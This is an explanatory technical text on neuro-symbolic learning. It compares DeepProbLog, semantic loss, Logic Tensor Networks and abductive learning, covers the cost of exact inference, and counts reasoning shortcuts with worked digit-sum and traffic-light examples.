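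Marra, Dumančić and colleagues include among their examples the rule that people under stress smoke, and give it a weight of 0.5. For a single person there are four possible worlds, and only stress without smoking breaks the rule. If this is the only rule, that world has a probability of about 0.17 and the other three have about 0.28 each. The two worlds with stress add up to 0.445, compared with 0.5 without the rule, so the rule makes its own condition less likely. In the alarm program, by contrast, `burglary` keeps its probability of 0.1 however many rules mention it, until someone observes one of the consequences.

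The same contrast exists between two kinds of graphical model, which are diagrams of how random variables depend on each other. Bayesian networks connect variables with arrows, often from causes to effects, while Markov networks use links without a direction. De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues (2020) draw the parallel with logic in *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. A definite clause has a direction, like an arrow, and suits knowledge about what causes what. A clause with several alternative conclusions has no such clear direction, so it works better as a constraint expressing that certain things go together.

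### Stable models combine the two styles

Suppose there are two rules: Mary smokes if John smokes and influences her, and John smokes if Mary smokes and influences him. If they influence each other, a world where both smoke satisfies these rules as constraints, even if neither has any other reason to smoke. But a proof that Mary smokes would depend on John smoking, which would depend on Mary smoking, so it would never reach a fact. Stable models exclude such worlds because everything true in a stable model needs support that doesn't depend on itself. Answer set programming uses this semantics. A designer can write some rules that derive conclusions and others that forbid combinations, and a solver then searches for the stable models.

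*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) connects neural networks to an answer set solver. For the addition of two digits, its program requires each image to have exactly one value, which gives 100 stable models, one for each pair of digits. The probability that the sum is 1 is the total probability of two of these models, (0, 1) and (1, 0). If a pair of digits allowed several stable models, NeurASP would divide that pair's probability equally among them.

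Their Sudoku experiment shows how constraints can improve perception. A network trained on 15 labelled images of Sudoku boards read only 15% of the test boards without a mistake. Forbidding repeated digits in a row, column or block raised this to 49%, and also requiring the board to have a solution raised it to 71%. With 25 training boards, the network did not need the constraints. Adding one rule, without retraining, allowed the same network to solve a variant in which cells a knight's move apart may not contain the same digit. However, the network had learned to recognise digits from labels. Sudoku rules alone could not have taught it to distinguish a 3 from a 7, because exchanging all the 3s and 7s on a valid board gives another valid board.

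### What a reader can follow

A proof shows the steps from concepts to answer and identifies which concepts mattered, which helps a reader check their grounding. If the driving system proves "stop" from `red_light` when the image shows only a pedestrian, the proof looks correct on its own, but anyone who compares it with the image can see the mistake.

One short proof is easy to read. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) includes several from its system, such as a derivation that one person in a family database is another's uncle. But a probability usually depends on many proofs. The burglary proof accounts for 69% of the probability that Mary calls, so showing it alone would be a fair summary. Two two-digit numbers can add up to 135 in 64 ways, each with its own proof. If the network is confident about the digits, one of these proofs has nearly all the probability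 and is a good explanation. If it is unsure, the most probable proof may have only a small share, and showing it alone will give readers a false impression of certainty.

Constraint-based reasoning provides only an assignment and the knowledge that it breaks none of the rules. Failures are easy to explain, since two 5s in one row are enough to show that a Sudoku board is invalid. Showing that a board is valid requires checking that 810 pairs of cells differ, and even those checks don't explain why a particular cell has to be a 7. The reason may be that every other digit leads to a contradiction elsewhere, which may take a long search to find. Results from weighted constraints are even harder to explain, because the chosen assignment may violate some rules and be chosen only because the alternatives score worse.

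For a rule as small as the driving one, the choice between proofs and constraints hardly matters, because a reader can take in the rule and all the concept values at a glance. In larger systems, proofs are usually better for explaining positive conclusions, and violated constraints for explaining rejections.

### Why exact answers are expensive

Finding one assignment that satisfies a set of constraints is already hard in general. Weighted model counting has to add up the probabilities of all satisfying assignments. It is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

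van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, illustrate the growth with digit sums. Six pairs of digits add up to 13, and 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. For numbers with 15 digits, listing the possibilities would mean going through about 10¹⁵ of them for each query. Checking any one pair is trivial.

The standard remedy is compilation, which rewrites the rules so that every "or" joins mutually exclusive alternatives and every "and" joins parts that share no facts. The corrected alarm calculation has this form because it combines "burglary, or no burglary and an earthquake" with "Mary hears the alarm". Replacing each "or" with addition and each "and" with multiplication turns the formula into an arithmetic circuit, which computes the exact probability in one pass, in time proportional to the circuit's size. The rewriting is still #P-hard, but the system can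 do it once and reuse the circuit with new probabilities throughout training.

However, the circuit itself can become exponentially large. In *KLay* (2024), Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires report circuits with 776 nodes for sums of one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. Networks of roads or links pose a similar problem, because the number of routes between two points can grow exponentially. In *DPNL* (2026), Valentin, Genevès and colleagues found that ProbLog could compute the probability of a connection in random graphs with five nodes but timed out with seven.

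KLay speeds up the evaluation of circuits on graphics processors. These processors work best on large, regular blocks of numbers, but the circuits are irregular and sparse, so earlier researchers had concluded that graphics processors were unsuitable for them. KLay merges duplicate nodes and sorts the nodes into layers, so the processor can compute each layer from the previous one in a single parallel operation. One pass over the training data for two-digit sums took 1.25 seconds with KLay and 323 seconds with DeepProbLog. For a path-finding task with a circuit of 1.1 million nodes, the time for one training step on the circuit fell from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds, less than the neural network needed. But KLay needs a circuit to start from, and in a test by Jiao and colleagues it did not finish within 24 hours on sums of four-digit numbers.

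### Searching without a complete circuit

Instead of building the whole circuit, DPNL fixes one concept at a time and checks whether the answer is already certain, already impossible or still open. It continues only with the open cases. In the alarm program, the search might start with whether Mary hears the alarm. If she doesn't, she cannot call, so the search can discard 70% of the probability without considering burglaries or earthquakes. If she hears it and there was a burglary, she certainly calls, which contributes 0.03. The case without a burglary is still open, and trying both values for the earthquake adds 0.0135, for a total of 0.0435.

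The search can also stop early and still give bounds on the probability. Before it reaches the earthquake, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.3. The probability is certain to lie between them, and they tighten with every case the search settles.

Valentin and colleagues compared this method with several others on digit sums. The table shows how often each system predicted the correct sum, with the average reasoning time per training example.

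| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91.0%, 0.48 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL (exact) | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | timed out |
| DPNL (stopped early) | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| Scallop (best 3 proofs) | 82.6%, 0.02 s | 75.2%, 0.95 s | timed out | timed out |
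| A-NeSI (prediction only) | 88.5%, 0.03 s | 78.0%, 0.02 s | 59.3%, 0.02 s | 70.2%, 0.01 s |

Exact DPNL is 16 times faster than DeepProbLog on two digits, but its time still grows exponentially, by a factor of 13 to 16 with each additional digit. Stopping early barely reduces accuracy up to four digits. At eight digits it becomes unreliable, with accuracy varying between runs by a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

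The network also learns almost nothing if the search is too short. On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a limit of 0.06 seconds per example gave 53%. Raising the limit to 0.08 seconds increased accuracy to 88%, and more time hardly helped.

### What approximations give up

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) attaches a tag to each fact and combines the tags whenever a rule applies. Changing the kind of tag switches the program between plain, probabilistic and trainable reasoning. One kind of tag keeps only the k most probable proofs. By choosing k, the designer controls the amount of work but not the size of the error, which depends on how much probability the discarded proofs had.

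That amount is largest at the start of training. An untrained network might give every digit a probability of 0.1, so each of the ten pairs that sum to 9 has a probability of 0.01, and the total is 0.1. With k = 3, Scallop would compute a total of 0.03, and training would reinforce three arbitrary pairs but not the other seven. This may be why Scallop's results on two-digit sums varied so much, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between runs, compared with less than 2 for exact DPNL.

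Using only the best proofs does not always reduce accuracy. On a leaf classification task with at most 120 combinations of concept values, Valentin and colleagues measured 77% accuracy both with the best proofs and with all of them, and using only the best took a tenth of the time. Timings depend heavily on the setup. Jiao and colleagues trained Scallop on four-digit sums in 74 minutes, but training exceeded a 24-hour limit in Valentin and colleagues' test.

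A-NeSI replaces the counting with a neural network that learns to predict its result. Training this second network requires no labelled images. The system generates as many examples as it needs by making up concept probabilities, drawing concept values from them and applying the rules to get the answer. The running time then grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits, but the predictions have no error bounds. The low figures in the table partly reflect short training. With 100 passes over the data instead of one, van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues reached 96.0% on two digits and 92.6% on four.

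When their system read the digits of two 15-digit numbers and then added them with the actual rules, 75.9% of the sums were correct. Since each sum involves 30 digits, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 99% per digit. When the second network predicted the sum directly, only 54.7% were correct. The approximation was therefore good enough to teach the concepts but not to replace the rules afterwards. On a harder task, finding the lowest-cost path across a 30 × 30 map, the approximation failed in training too, with an accuracy of 17%, probably because errors in the second network pushed the concept extractor in the wrong direction.

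DeepProofLog assigns probabilities to the steps of a proof rather than to the truth of facts, so each one is the probability that the system chooses a particular rule. When proving `alarm`, for example, it might choose the burglary rule with probability 0.7 and the earthquake rule with probability 0.3. Since it can take only one path at a time, adding up the probabilities of the successful paths never counts anything twice. The result is the probability that the system's search ends in a proof that Mary calls, which may differ from the probability that she calls.

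This approach scaled much further on digit sums. Training took 42 minutes for 15-digit numbers, compared with 917 for A-NeSI. For 100-digit numbers, training took 106 minutes and 37.8% of the sums were correct. That score is high, since it requires about 99.5% accuracy on each of the 200 digits. A variant that samples proofs instead of covering all of them got every sum wrong for numbers with 100 or more digits.

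Much of the gain comes from the structure of addition. A program that adds two long numbers column by column only has to remember the carry, so it never needs to list 10¹⁵ possibilities. Different readings of the digits also exclude each other, so adding up paths causes no double counting here under either kind of probability. Digit sums are therefore a weaker test of scaling than they appear, because the exponential growth comes from one way of computing the answer, not from the problem itself.

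### The charge that such systems cannot scale

Marra, Genevès and colleagues list this charge among the common misconceptions about the field. They reply that the cost depends on the representation, the structure of the problem and the accuracy required, and that circuits, faster hardware, sampling and early stopping each address a different part of it. Their most practical example is protein design, where training can handle samples with several thousand interacting amino acids because it replaces one global calculation with many local ones. The hardness of exact inference, they argue, is no reason to write off the field as a whole. (Giuseppe Marra is also an author of *DeepProofLog*, and Pierre Genevès of *DPNL*.)

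The measurements support this reply where a problem has structure to exploit or where an approximate answer is good enough. They don't show that exact inference scales on arbitrary rules. Exact DPNL ran out of time even on 9 × 9 Sudoku boards. The version that stops early classified 75.7% of the boards correctly, starting from a network that could already recognise digits.

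## Choosing where the rules act: output layer, training loss or corrected labels

The rules can form a layer between the concepts and the answer, so that every answer passes through them. They can instead add a term to the training loss, or correct the network's concept labels, which the network then learns from as if a person had supplied them. This choice largely determines what guarantees and explanations the finished system can offer, but it has much less effect on what the concepts come to mean.

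A smaller version of digit addition lets the reader follow a training step by hand. Two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label gives only their sum. For one pair of images, the network returns a probability of 0.6 that the left digit is a 1 and 0.3 that the right digit is. These are the values from the "exactly one" example, so if the two digits are independent, the probabilities are again 0.42 for the reading (1, 0), 0.12 for (0, 1), 0.18 for (1, 1) and 0.28 for (0, 0).

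### DeepProbLog: a reasoning layer

DeepProbLog computes the probability of an answer y by adding up all the concept assignments c that lead to it:

p(y | x; K) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c for which c and y together satisfy K

The sums 0, 1 and 2 therefore have probabilities of 0.28, 0.54 and 0.18. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the labelled sum's probability. This loss is −ln 0.54 ≈ 0.62 if the label is 1 and −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.71 if it is 2.

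Reducing the loss requires calculating how the answer's probability changes with each output of the network. In *DeepProbLog*, every node of the arithmetic circuit holds a probability and its derivatives. An "or" node adds its inputs' probabilities and derivatives, while an "and" node multiplies the probabilities and combines the derivatives by the product rule. For a labelled sum of 1, one pass through the circuit gives the probability 0.54 and the derivatives 0.4 and −0.2. Raising the left digit's probability of being a 1 by 0.01 would therefore raise the probability of the labelled sum by 0.004, while the same change for the right digit would lower it by 0.002. Training therefore increases the left digit's probability and lowers the right digit's. The network's weights can be adjusted using only these derivatives from the program, which doesn't need access to the network's internals.

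The same calculation can train numbers in the program. In one of the paper's examples, a player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network has to learn to recognise heads, and the program has to learn the proportion of red balls, from data that record only wins and losses. At one point in training, the network gives the coins probabilities of heads of 0.9 and 0.2. After a win, the derivative for the first coin is 0.4 and for the second only 0.05, so most of the correction goes to the coin that already has the higher probability of heads.

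After training, the same program computes the probability of every possible answer and returns the most probable answer, which is 1 for this pair of images.

### The semantic loss: a penalty for breaking the rules

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add the rules to the loss instead. For a rule α and output probabilities pᵢ, the penalty is

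L(α, p) = −ln Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

The sum covers every assignment that satisfies α. The first product covers the variables that are true in the assignment and the second those that are false. The penalty is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. Xu and colleagues derive it from a list of axioms, one of which is that a stricter rule never has a lower penalty, and prove that no other function satisfies them all, apart from a constant factor. The full training objective is

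existing loss + w · semantic loss

where the designer chooses the weight w.

In the original experiments, the rules relate a network's outputs to each other. Marconato and colleagues describe how the penalty can also link concepts to answers. The network then predicts both the digits and the sum. An ordinary loss trains the predicted sum on the labels, and the penalty pushes the predicted digits towards values that fit the label. For the two images, the penalty is 0.62 if the label is 1 and 1.71 if the label is 2.

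DeepProbLog gives the same numbers, because both methods count the same assignments. Apart from the weight w, the penalty pushes the digit probabilities in the same way as the reasoning layer. Marconato and colleagues report that the two designs also have the same effect on the concept extractor when training reaches an optimum. Moving the rules from a layer into the loss therefore does not fix wrongly grounded concepts.

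The designs differ in whether the system applies the rules when in use. A system trained with the semantic loss does not apply them and takes the sum directly from the network.

The penalty also helps the network learn from unlabelled images. The rule that an image belongs to exactly one of ten classes rewards the network for assigning each image clearly to one class. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, this raised test accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images were labelled, it made no noticeable difference, because a network that fits its training labels already satisfies the rule.

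### Logic Tensor Networks: a fuzzy satisfaction score

Logic Tensor Networks also put the rules in the loss, but measure how far they hold by fuzzy logic:

loss = 1 − satisfaction of the rules

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, write the addition rule as "there exist two digits that add up to the label, such that the left image shows one and the right image the other". The "and" is the product operator. For "there exist", they take a generalised mean of the values a₁ to aₙ of all the digit pairs with the right sum:

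((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. A sum of 1 has two candidate pairs, with values of 0.42 and 0.12, so with p = 1 the satisfaction is 0.27 and the loss is 0.73. A sum of 2 has only one candidate pair, so the satisfaction is 0.18 and the loss is 0.82.

With p = 1, a network that reads (1, 0) with complete certainty scores only 0.5 on a label of 1, because the average includes the value 0 for the other candidate. With p = 6 it scores 0.89, but a high p early in training favours whichever candidate starts with the highest value. On multi-digit sums, Badreddine and colleagues got poor results with p = 2 throughout and the most promising ones by raising p gradually from 1 to 6. Keeping p at 1 also taught the network the digits, though they concede that the satisfaction value then means little as a measure of whether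 the rule holds.

The product "and" again gives weak corrections when its inputs are low. For a label of 2, the derivatives are only 0.18 times those of the logarithmic losses. Logic Tensor Networks partly offset this with their "for all" operator, which gives more weight to the examples that satisfy the rule least.

In the version Marconato and colleagues describe, the system at inference takes the most probable value of each concept, then picks the answer that best satisfies the rules. In this example, the concept values are (1, 0) and the answer is a sum of 1.

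### Abductive learning: corrected labels

Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to something that would explain it. In abductive learning the observation is the labelled answer. The network first reads the concepts. If its reading doesn't give the labelled answer under the rules, a logical reasoner finds readings that do, selects the one closest to the network's own, and passes it back to the network as the correct label. As a formula,

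ĉ = argmin d(c̄, c′), over all c′ that satisfy K together with the answer y

where c̄ is the network's reading and d measures distance, for example by counting changed concepts. The loss is then −ln p(ĉ | x), as in ordinary training with labelled concepts.

For the two images, the network's most probable reading is (1, 0). If the label is 1, this reading fits, so the system keeps it and trains on it with a loss of −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. If the label is 2, only (1, 1) fits, so the reasoner changes the second digit to a 1, and the loss is 1.71. After training, the network reads the digits and the rules add them.

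Larger problems need a search. In *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2018) trained a system on labelled equations. The system used heuristic trial and error to replace some of the network's outputs with blanks until the reasoner could fill them in consistently. If each of m images has N possible values, there can be up to Nᵐ candidate labellings. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 87 ways for two two-digit numbers to add up to 86, only one of which matches the images. If the system selects a wrong candidate, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to produce it again.

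Hu and colleagues address this by introducing the rules in stages. They group rules that depend on each other, start with the simplest group, and move on once the network recognises every concept in it better than chance. The search at each stage is then mostly over the new concepts. They report faster and more stable training on digit sums, chess problems and legal judgments. However, the method selects training examples whose concepts belong to the current stage, which seems to require more information about the concepts than the answers alone usually provide.

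The table compares the four designs on the same pair of images.

| Design | Loss if the sum is 1 | Loss if the sum is 2 | How the system chooses an answer in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.62 | 1.71 | Most probable answer under the rules |
| Semantic loss | 0.62, plus the ordinary loss | 1.71, plus the ordinary loss | The network predicts it directly |
| Logic Tensor Networks (p = 1) | 0.73 | 0.82 | Best fit between the rules and the most probable concepts |
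| Abductive learning | 0.87 | 1.71 | Rules applied to the most probable concepts |

### What remains of the rules after training

DeepProbLog and abductive learning still use the rules after training, so their outputs never violate them. An answer incompatible with every reading of the digits has a probability of exactly zero. The reasoning can also be inspected, which Marra, Genevès and colleagues count as an advantage over designs that turn the rules into a training objective.

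Inspecting a probabilistic layer takes some care because its answer doesn't come from a single reading. Suppose the network gives each of two digits a probability of 0.55 of being a 1 and 0.45 of being a 0. The most probable reading is (1, 1), at 0.30, but the most probable sum is 1, at 0.495, because both (0, 1) and (1, 0) contribute to it. DeepProbLog would answer 1, whereas a system that applies the rules to the most probable concepts would answer 2. A user who sees only the rounded concepts (1, 1) next to the answer 1 would suspect an arithmetic error, so the explanation has to include the probabilities.

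With the semantic loss, the network can still read the digits as (1, 0) and give a sum of 2. Xu and colleagues' results on two tasks show how often a network can break rules it was trained to follow. One task was to mark the shortest path on a 4 × 4 grid with some links missing, and the other was to predict how people rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. The table gives test results without and with the semantic loss.

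| Task | Valid outputs | Entirely correct outputs | Individual values correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 7.0% → 69.9% | 5.6% → 28.5% | 85.9% → 83.1% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% → 55.3% | 1.0% → 13.6% | 75.8% → 72.4% |

The penalty made valid outputs at least ten times as common and only slightly reduced the accuracy of individual values. Still, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings were invalid. Marconato and colleagues note that compliance would require the penalty to be exactly zero in training, and that even then it might not carry over to new inputs. The advantage of this approach is that the trained system no longer needs the circuit that computes the penalty, which saves memory, and produces an answer in a single pass through the network.

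Logic Tensor Networks fall in between, because they can use the rules when choosing an answer, but only after fixing the concepts. Suppose a rule forbids a traffic light from being both red and green, and the network gives the two colours values of 0.6 and 0.55. Both count as true, and no choice of answer can remove the contradiction. The rules are still useful for answering queries. After training a classifier on measurements of crabs, Badreddine and colleagues queried a statement that was not among its rules, such as "every blue crab is male", and found that its truth value moved towards false, as it should.

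### Layers that enforce hard constraints

A layer at the end of the network can enforce the rules on every output. The semantic probabilistic layer, which Kareem Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives all outputs that violate the rules a probability of zero and rescales the rest. Suppose exactly one of two labels must be true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The two valid combinations then have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.12, which become 0.78 and 0.22 after rescaling.

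CCN+ (Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2024) is a layer that works with fuzzy values. Marconato and colleagues say that such layers fix the contradictions that Logic Tensor Networks can produce, because the layers make all outputs comply with the rules. For the rule "if the light is red, stop", a very simple fuzzy layer could raise the value of "stop" to at least that of "red light".

This guarantee can take a lot of computation, because rescaling requires the total probability of all valid outputs, which is again weighted model counting. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) compared methods on finding the path with the lowest total weight across maps from the game Warcraft. The semantic probabilistic layer was correct on 78.2% of the 12 × 12 maps and timed out on 30 × 30 maps. Four approximate methods scored between 94% and 99% on the smaller maps. An output can satisfy every constraint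 and still be wrong, because a valid path need not have the lowest weight.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues distinguish between encouraging a network to follow rules and enforcing them, and point out that the two can require very different amounts of computation. A rough signal may be enough for training, while guaranteeing that the network follows the rules in use may require an exact check. Designers can therefore train with approximate rules that take little computation and apply exact ones afterwards, as in the A-NeSI experiment on 15-digit sums.

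### The reasoner need not be differentiable

A neuro-symbolic system can be trained without a differentiable reasoner. It is often assumed to need one because a logical solver that returns one discrete solution has no useful derivatives, but Marra, Genevès and colleagues list this assumption among the field's misconceptions. Training needs a direction in which to change the network's weights, and there are ways to find one without differentiating the reasoner. Abductive learning is the simplest example, since the reasoner only supplies labels.

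Seibt and colleagues use expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method for models with hidden variables, to show how close this is to ordinary training. Their method, EM-NeSy, alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, the reasoner computes how probable each reading is once the answer is known:

p(c | y, x) = p(c | x) · p(y | c) / p(y | x)

In the maximisation step, the network trains on these probabilities as soft labels. For the two images and a label of 1, the reading (1, 0) has probability 0.42/0.54 = 0.78, and (0, 1) has probability 0.22. The left digit's target is therefore 0.78, up from 0.6, and the right digit's is 0.22, down from 0.3.

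Seibt and colleagues prove that, with exact inference, training on these soft labels changes the network in the same way as differentiating through the reasoner. In the example, the correction to the network's raw score for each digit is the target minus the current probability, which is 0.18 for the left digit and −0.08 for the right. DeepProbLog's derivatives of 0.4 and −0.2 lead to the same two corrections.

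Abductive learning uses the hard targets 1 and 0, which give corrections of 0.4 and −0.3. Each has the same sign as the other method's correction but is two to four times as large. If the images really show a 0 and a 1, both methods make the network worse on this pair, and abductive learning does so faster.

Methods based on solvers construct a substitute for the true derivative, which is almost always zero. For example, a small change in the length of a road usually leaves the shortest route unchanged. I-MLE (Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi, 2021) adds random noise to the solver's inputs, calls the solver several times, and uses the differences between the solutions as a training signal. Black-box differentiation (Vlastelica and colleagues, 2020) similarly builds its substitute gradient from additional solver calls.

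Such methods work well when a fast solver exists. Seibt and colleagues report that I-MLE found the right path on 93.4% of the 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, more than any other method they compared. But they consider it impractical for recognising valid Sudoku boards from images, because finding the most probable valid board for each training example would take too much computation.

### Speed, memory and poor solutions

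Avoiding differentiation can save a lot of memory. Differentiating through an algorithm that works in many rounds requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results, whereas EM-NeSy needs only the final probabilities. The table shows Seibt and colleagues' results for sums of two long numbers. The first two rows use the same algorithm for exact inference.

| Training method | 15 digits | 100 digits |
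|---|---|---|
| Differentiating through the reasoner | 72.8%, 7.9 min | 11.6%, 36.3 min |
| EM-NeSy, soft labels | 74.9%, 2.0 min | 9.2%, 8.5 min |
| EM-NeSy, single best reading | 30.4%, 2.4 min | 0%, 13.1 min |

At 100 digits, soft labels also reduced peak memory from 90.6 to 35.5 gigabytes. Soft labels bring no such saving when the rules fit into a compact circuit, because differentiating the circuit already computes them quickly. The accuracies in the first two rows differ by less than the variation between runs, as expected from the proof.

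The last row is relevant to abductive learning because when Hu and colleagues' selection rule picks the most probable reading that fits the answer, it does the same as this version of EM-NeSy. Even with four-digit numbers, this version's accuracy averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 33 points, compared with 92.5% for soft labels. Seibt and colleagues attribute this to poor local optima, solutions that no small change can improve although much better ones exist. Committing to one reading early is risky, though abductive systems with other search strategies may do better.

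Approximate soft labels carry a different risk, because training with them can become unreliable on larger problems. One version of EM-NeSy samples readings and weights each by the fraction of constraints it satisfies, since a random reading almost never satisfies all the constraints of a Sudoku. On 4 × 4 boards it reached 86.3% accuracy in 1.4 minutes, while differentiating through an approximate reasoner took 38 minutes to reach 87.8%. On 9 × 9 boards its accuracy was 53.3%, little better than guessing. On the large Warcraft maps it averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points.

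Fuzzy training is fast but can get stuck. Badreddine and colleagues found that Logic Tensor Networks took about as long to train on digit sums as ordinary image networks and reached an accuracy similar to DeepProbLog's. However, about one run in five got stuck at the start, so they reported the average of the best 10 of 15 runs for both their system and the baseline. A designer who trains only once should expect worse results than these on average.

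Soft labels do not remove the problem either. In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) analyse a form of abductive learning that keeps all the candidates and weights them by probability. They prove that its updates descend a rescaled semantic loss. The reasoning layer, the penalty and this version of corrected labels therefore reward the same readings. Gao and Jiang also show that training can settle on wrong concepts that violate some of the rules, even when only the correct concepts satisfy them all. A designer can at least detect this failure, because it produces wrong answers on the training data.

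Wrong concepts that fit all the answers are harder to detect, and training can make them permanent early on. Gao and Jiang prove this for networks with fixed features, under limits on the step size. If any two sets of concept labels that fit the answers differ in at least two places, training can no longer change the network's reading once the total probability of all the fitting sets exceeds one half. The readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) differ in two places, and their total probability is 0.54. If this pair of images were the whole training set, the network would already be certain to end up with (1, 0), even if the images showed a 0 and a 1. With more examples, the total includes only sets of labels that fit every answer at once, so training has longer to correct the network's reading. The outcome can also depend on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. In Gao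 and Jiang's experiments, SGD and Adam led to different concepts from the same answers and rules.

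## How a system can give correct answers with wrong concepts

Suppose the driving system swaps two concepts. It sets `red_light` to true when someone is crossing the road, and `pedestrian` to true when the light is red. The car still makes the right decision every time, because the rule requires it to stop in either case. Comparing its decisions with the correct ones would never reveal the mistake. This kind of mistake is called a reasoning shortcut, where a system assigns the wrong meanings to its concepts but still gets correct answers under the rules.

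Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out that a shortcut does no harm as long as only the answers matter. It causes problems when someone reads the concepts as an explanation or reuses them under other rules, for example in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights.

### Why more data may not help

Digit addition has shortcuts too if the training data is limited. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues describe a training set with only two kinds of examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The correct reading of the digits fits both labels, but so does this one:

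| Digit in the image | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Suppose a network is trained on images of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5. The two sums have no digit in common, so 60 readings fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. A million more images of the same sums would leave all 60 in place, but different sums would help. An example of 4 + 4 = 8 forces the network to read a 4 as 4, and therefore a 5 as 5. An example of 2 + 2 = 4 does the same for 2 and 3.

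In the driving task, the swapped concepts give the correct label for every combination of lights and pedestrians, so even training images that show all of these combinations would not rule out the swap.

Reasoning shortcuts differ in this respect from the better-known shortcuts in machine learning, where a network relies on an accidental pattern in its data. For example, it may rely on a watermark that appears on most pictures of one class, a mistake that pictures without the watermark expose. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) note in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that selective data can also cause reasoning shortcuts, but that the rules alone may be enough to cause them.

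Weaker labels make the problem worse. Marra, Genevès and colleagues describe a version of digit addition without any labelled sums. The network is given three images and trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. If the data covers all such triples and one network reads every image, this is the only shortcut, because the network must read a 9 as nine times its reading of a 1, and so can read a 1 only as 0 or 1. Even a single shortcut can be a serious problem, since returning 0 for everything is much easier to learn than recognising handwriting.

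### The map from true to learned concepts

To count shortcuts, one needs a precise description of what a network has learned. Let g stand for the true concepts in an input, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and let f(x) be the probabilities that the network assigns to the possible concept combinations for input x. The map α (alpha) links the two:

α(g) = E[f(x) | g]

α(g) is the network's average output over all inputs whose true concepts are g. The map is deterministic if, for each g, the network returns one combination with certainty. If the concepts are correctly grounded, α(g) = g.

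Let β(c) be the answer that the rules derive from a concept combination c. A deterministic map produces only correct answers in training if

β(α(g)) = β(g), for every g that occurs in the training data

The left side is the answer derived from the learned concepts and the right side is the answer derived from the true ones. Any map that satisfies this condition, apart from the correct one, is a deterministic reasoning shortcut. A map that is correct for all the combinations in the training data but wrong for others also counts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues give the resulting count:

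number of deterministic shortcuts = number of deterministic maps that satisfy the condition − 1

The formula already subtracts the correct map, so any result above zero means that shortcuts exist.

The count depends on three assumptions: the concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the answer, each input determines its true concepts, and each combination of concepts determines a single answer. A photograph in which a lorry hides the traffic light would violate the second assumption.

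### Two counts by hand

The driving rule depends on two concepts, which give four possible situations: neither hazard, a red light, a pedestrian, or both. A deterministic map assigns one of four readings to each situation, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. The table shows three that always lead to the correct answer.

| True situation | Correct map | Swapped | Everything is a red light | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
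| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Proceed |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light | Stop |

"Proceed" follows only from the reading "neither", so the network has to read the first situation correctly. It can give each of the other three situations any of the three readings that lead to "stop". This gives 1 × 3³ = 27 maps that fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

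The second count is for exclusive or (XOR), where the answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. There are again 256 maps. The answers stay correct if the network reads 00 and 11 each as either 00 or 11, and reads 01 and 10 each as either 01 or 10. So 2² × 2² = 16 maps fit, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

If the network reads each bit separately, only one wrong reading remains. A network that returns the same value for every bit would get some answers wrong, but one that swaps 0 and 1 would fit all the data, because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) traces shortcuts in general to symmetries of this kind in the constraints.

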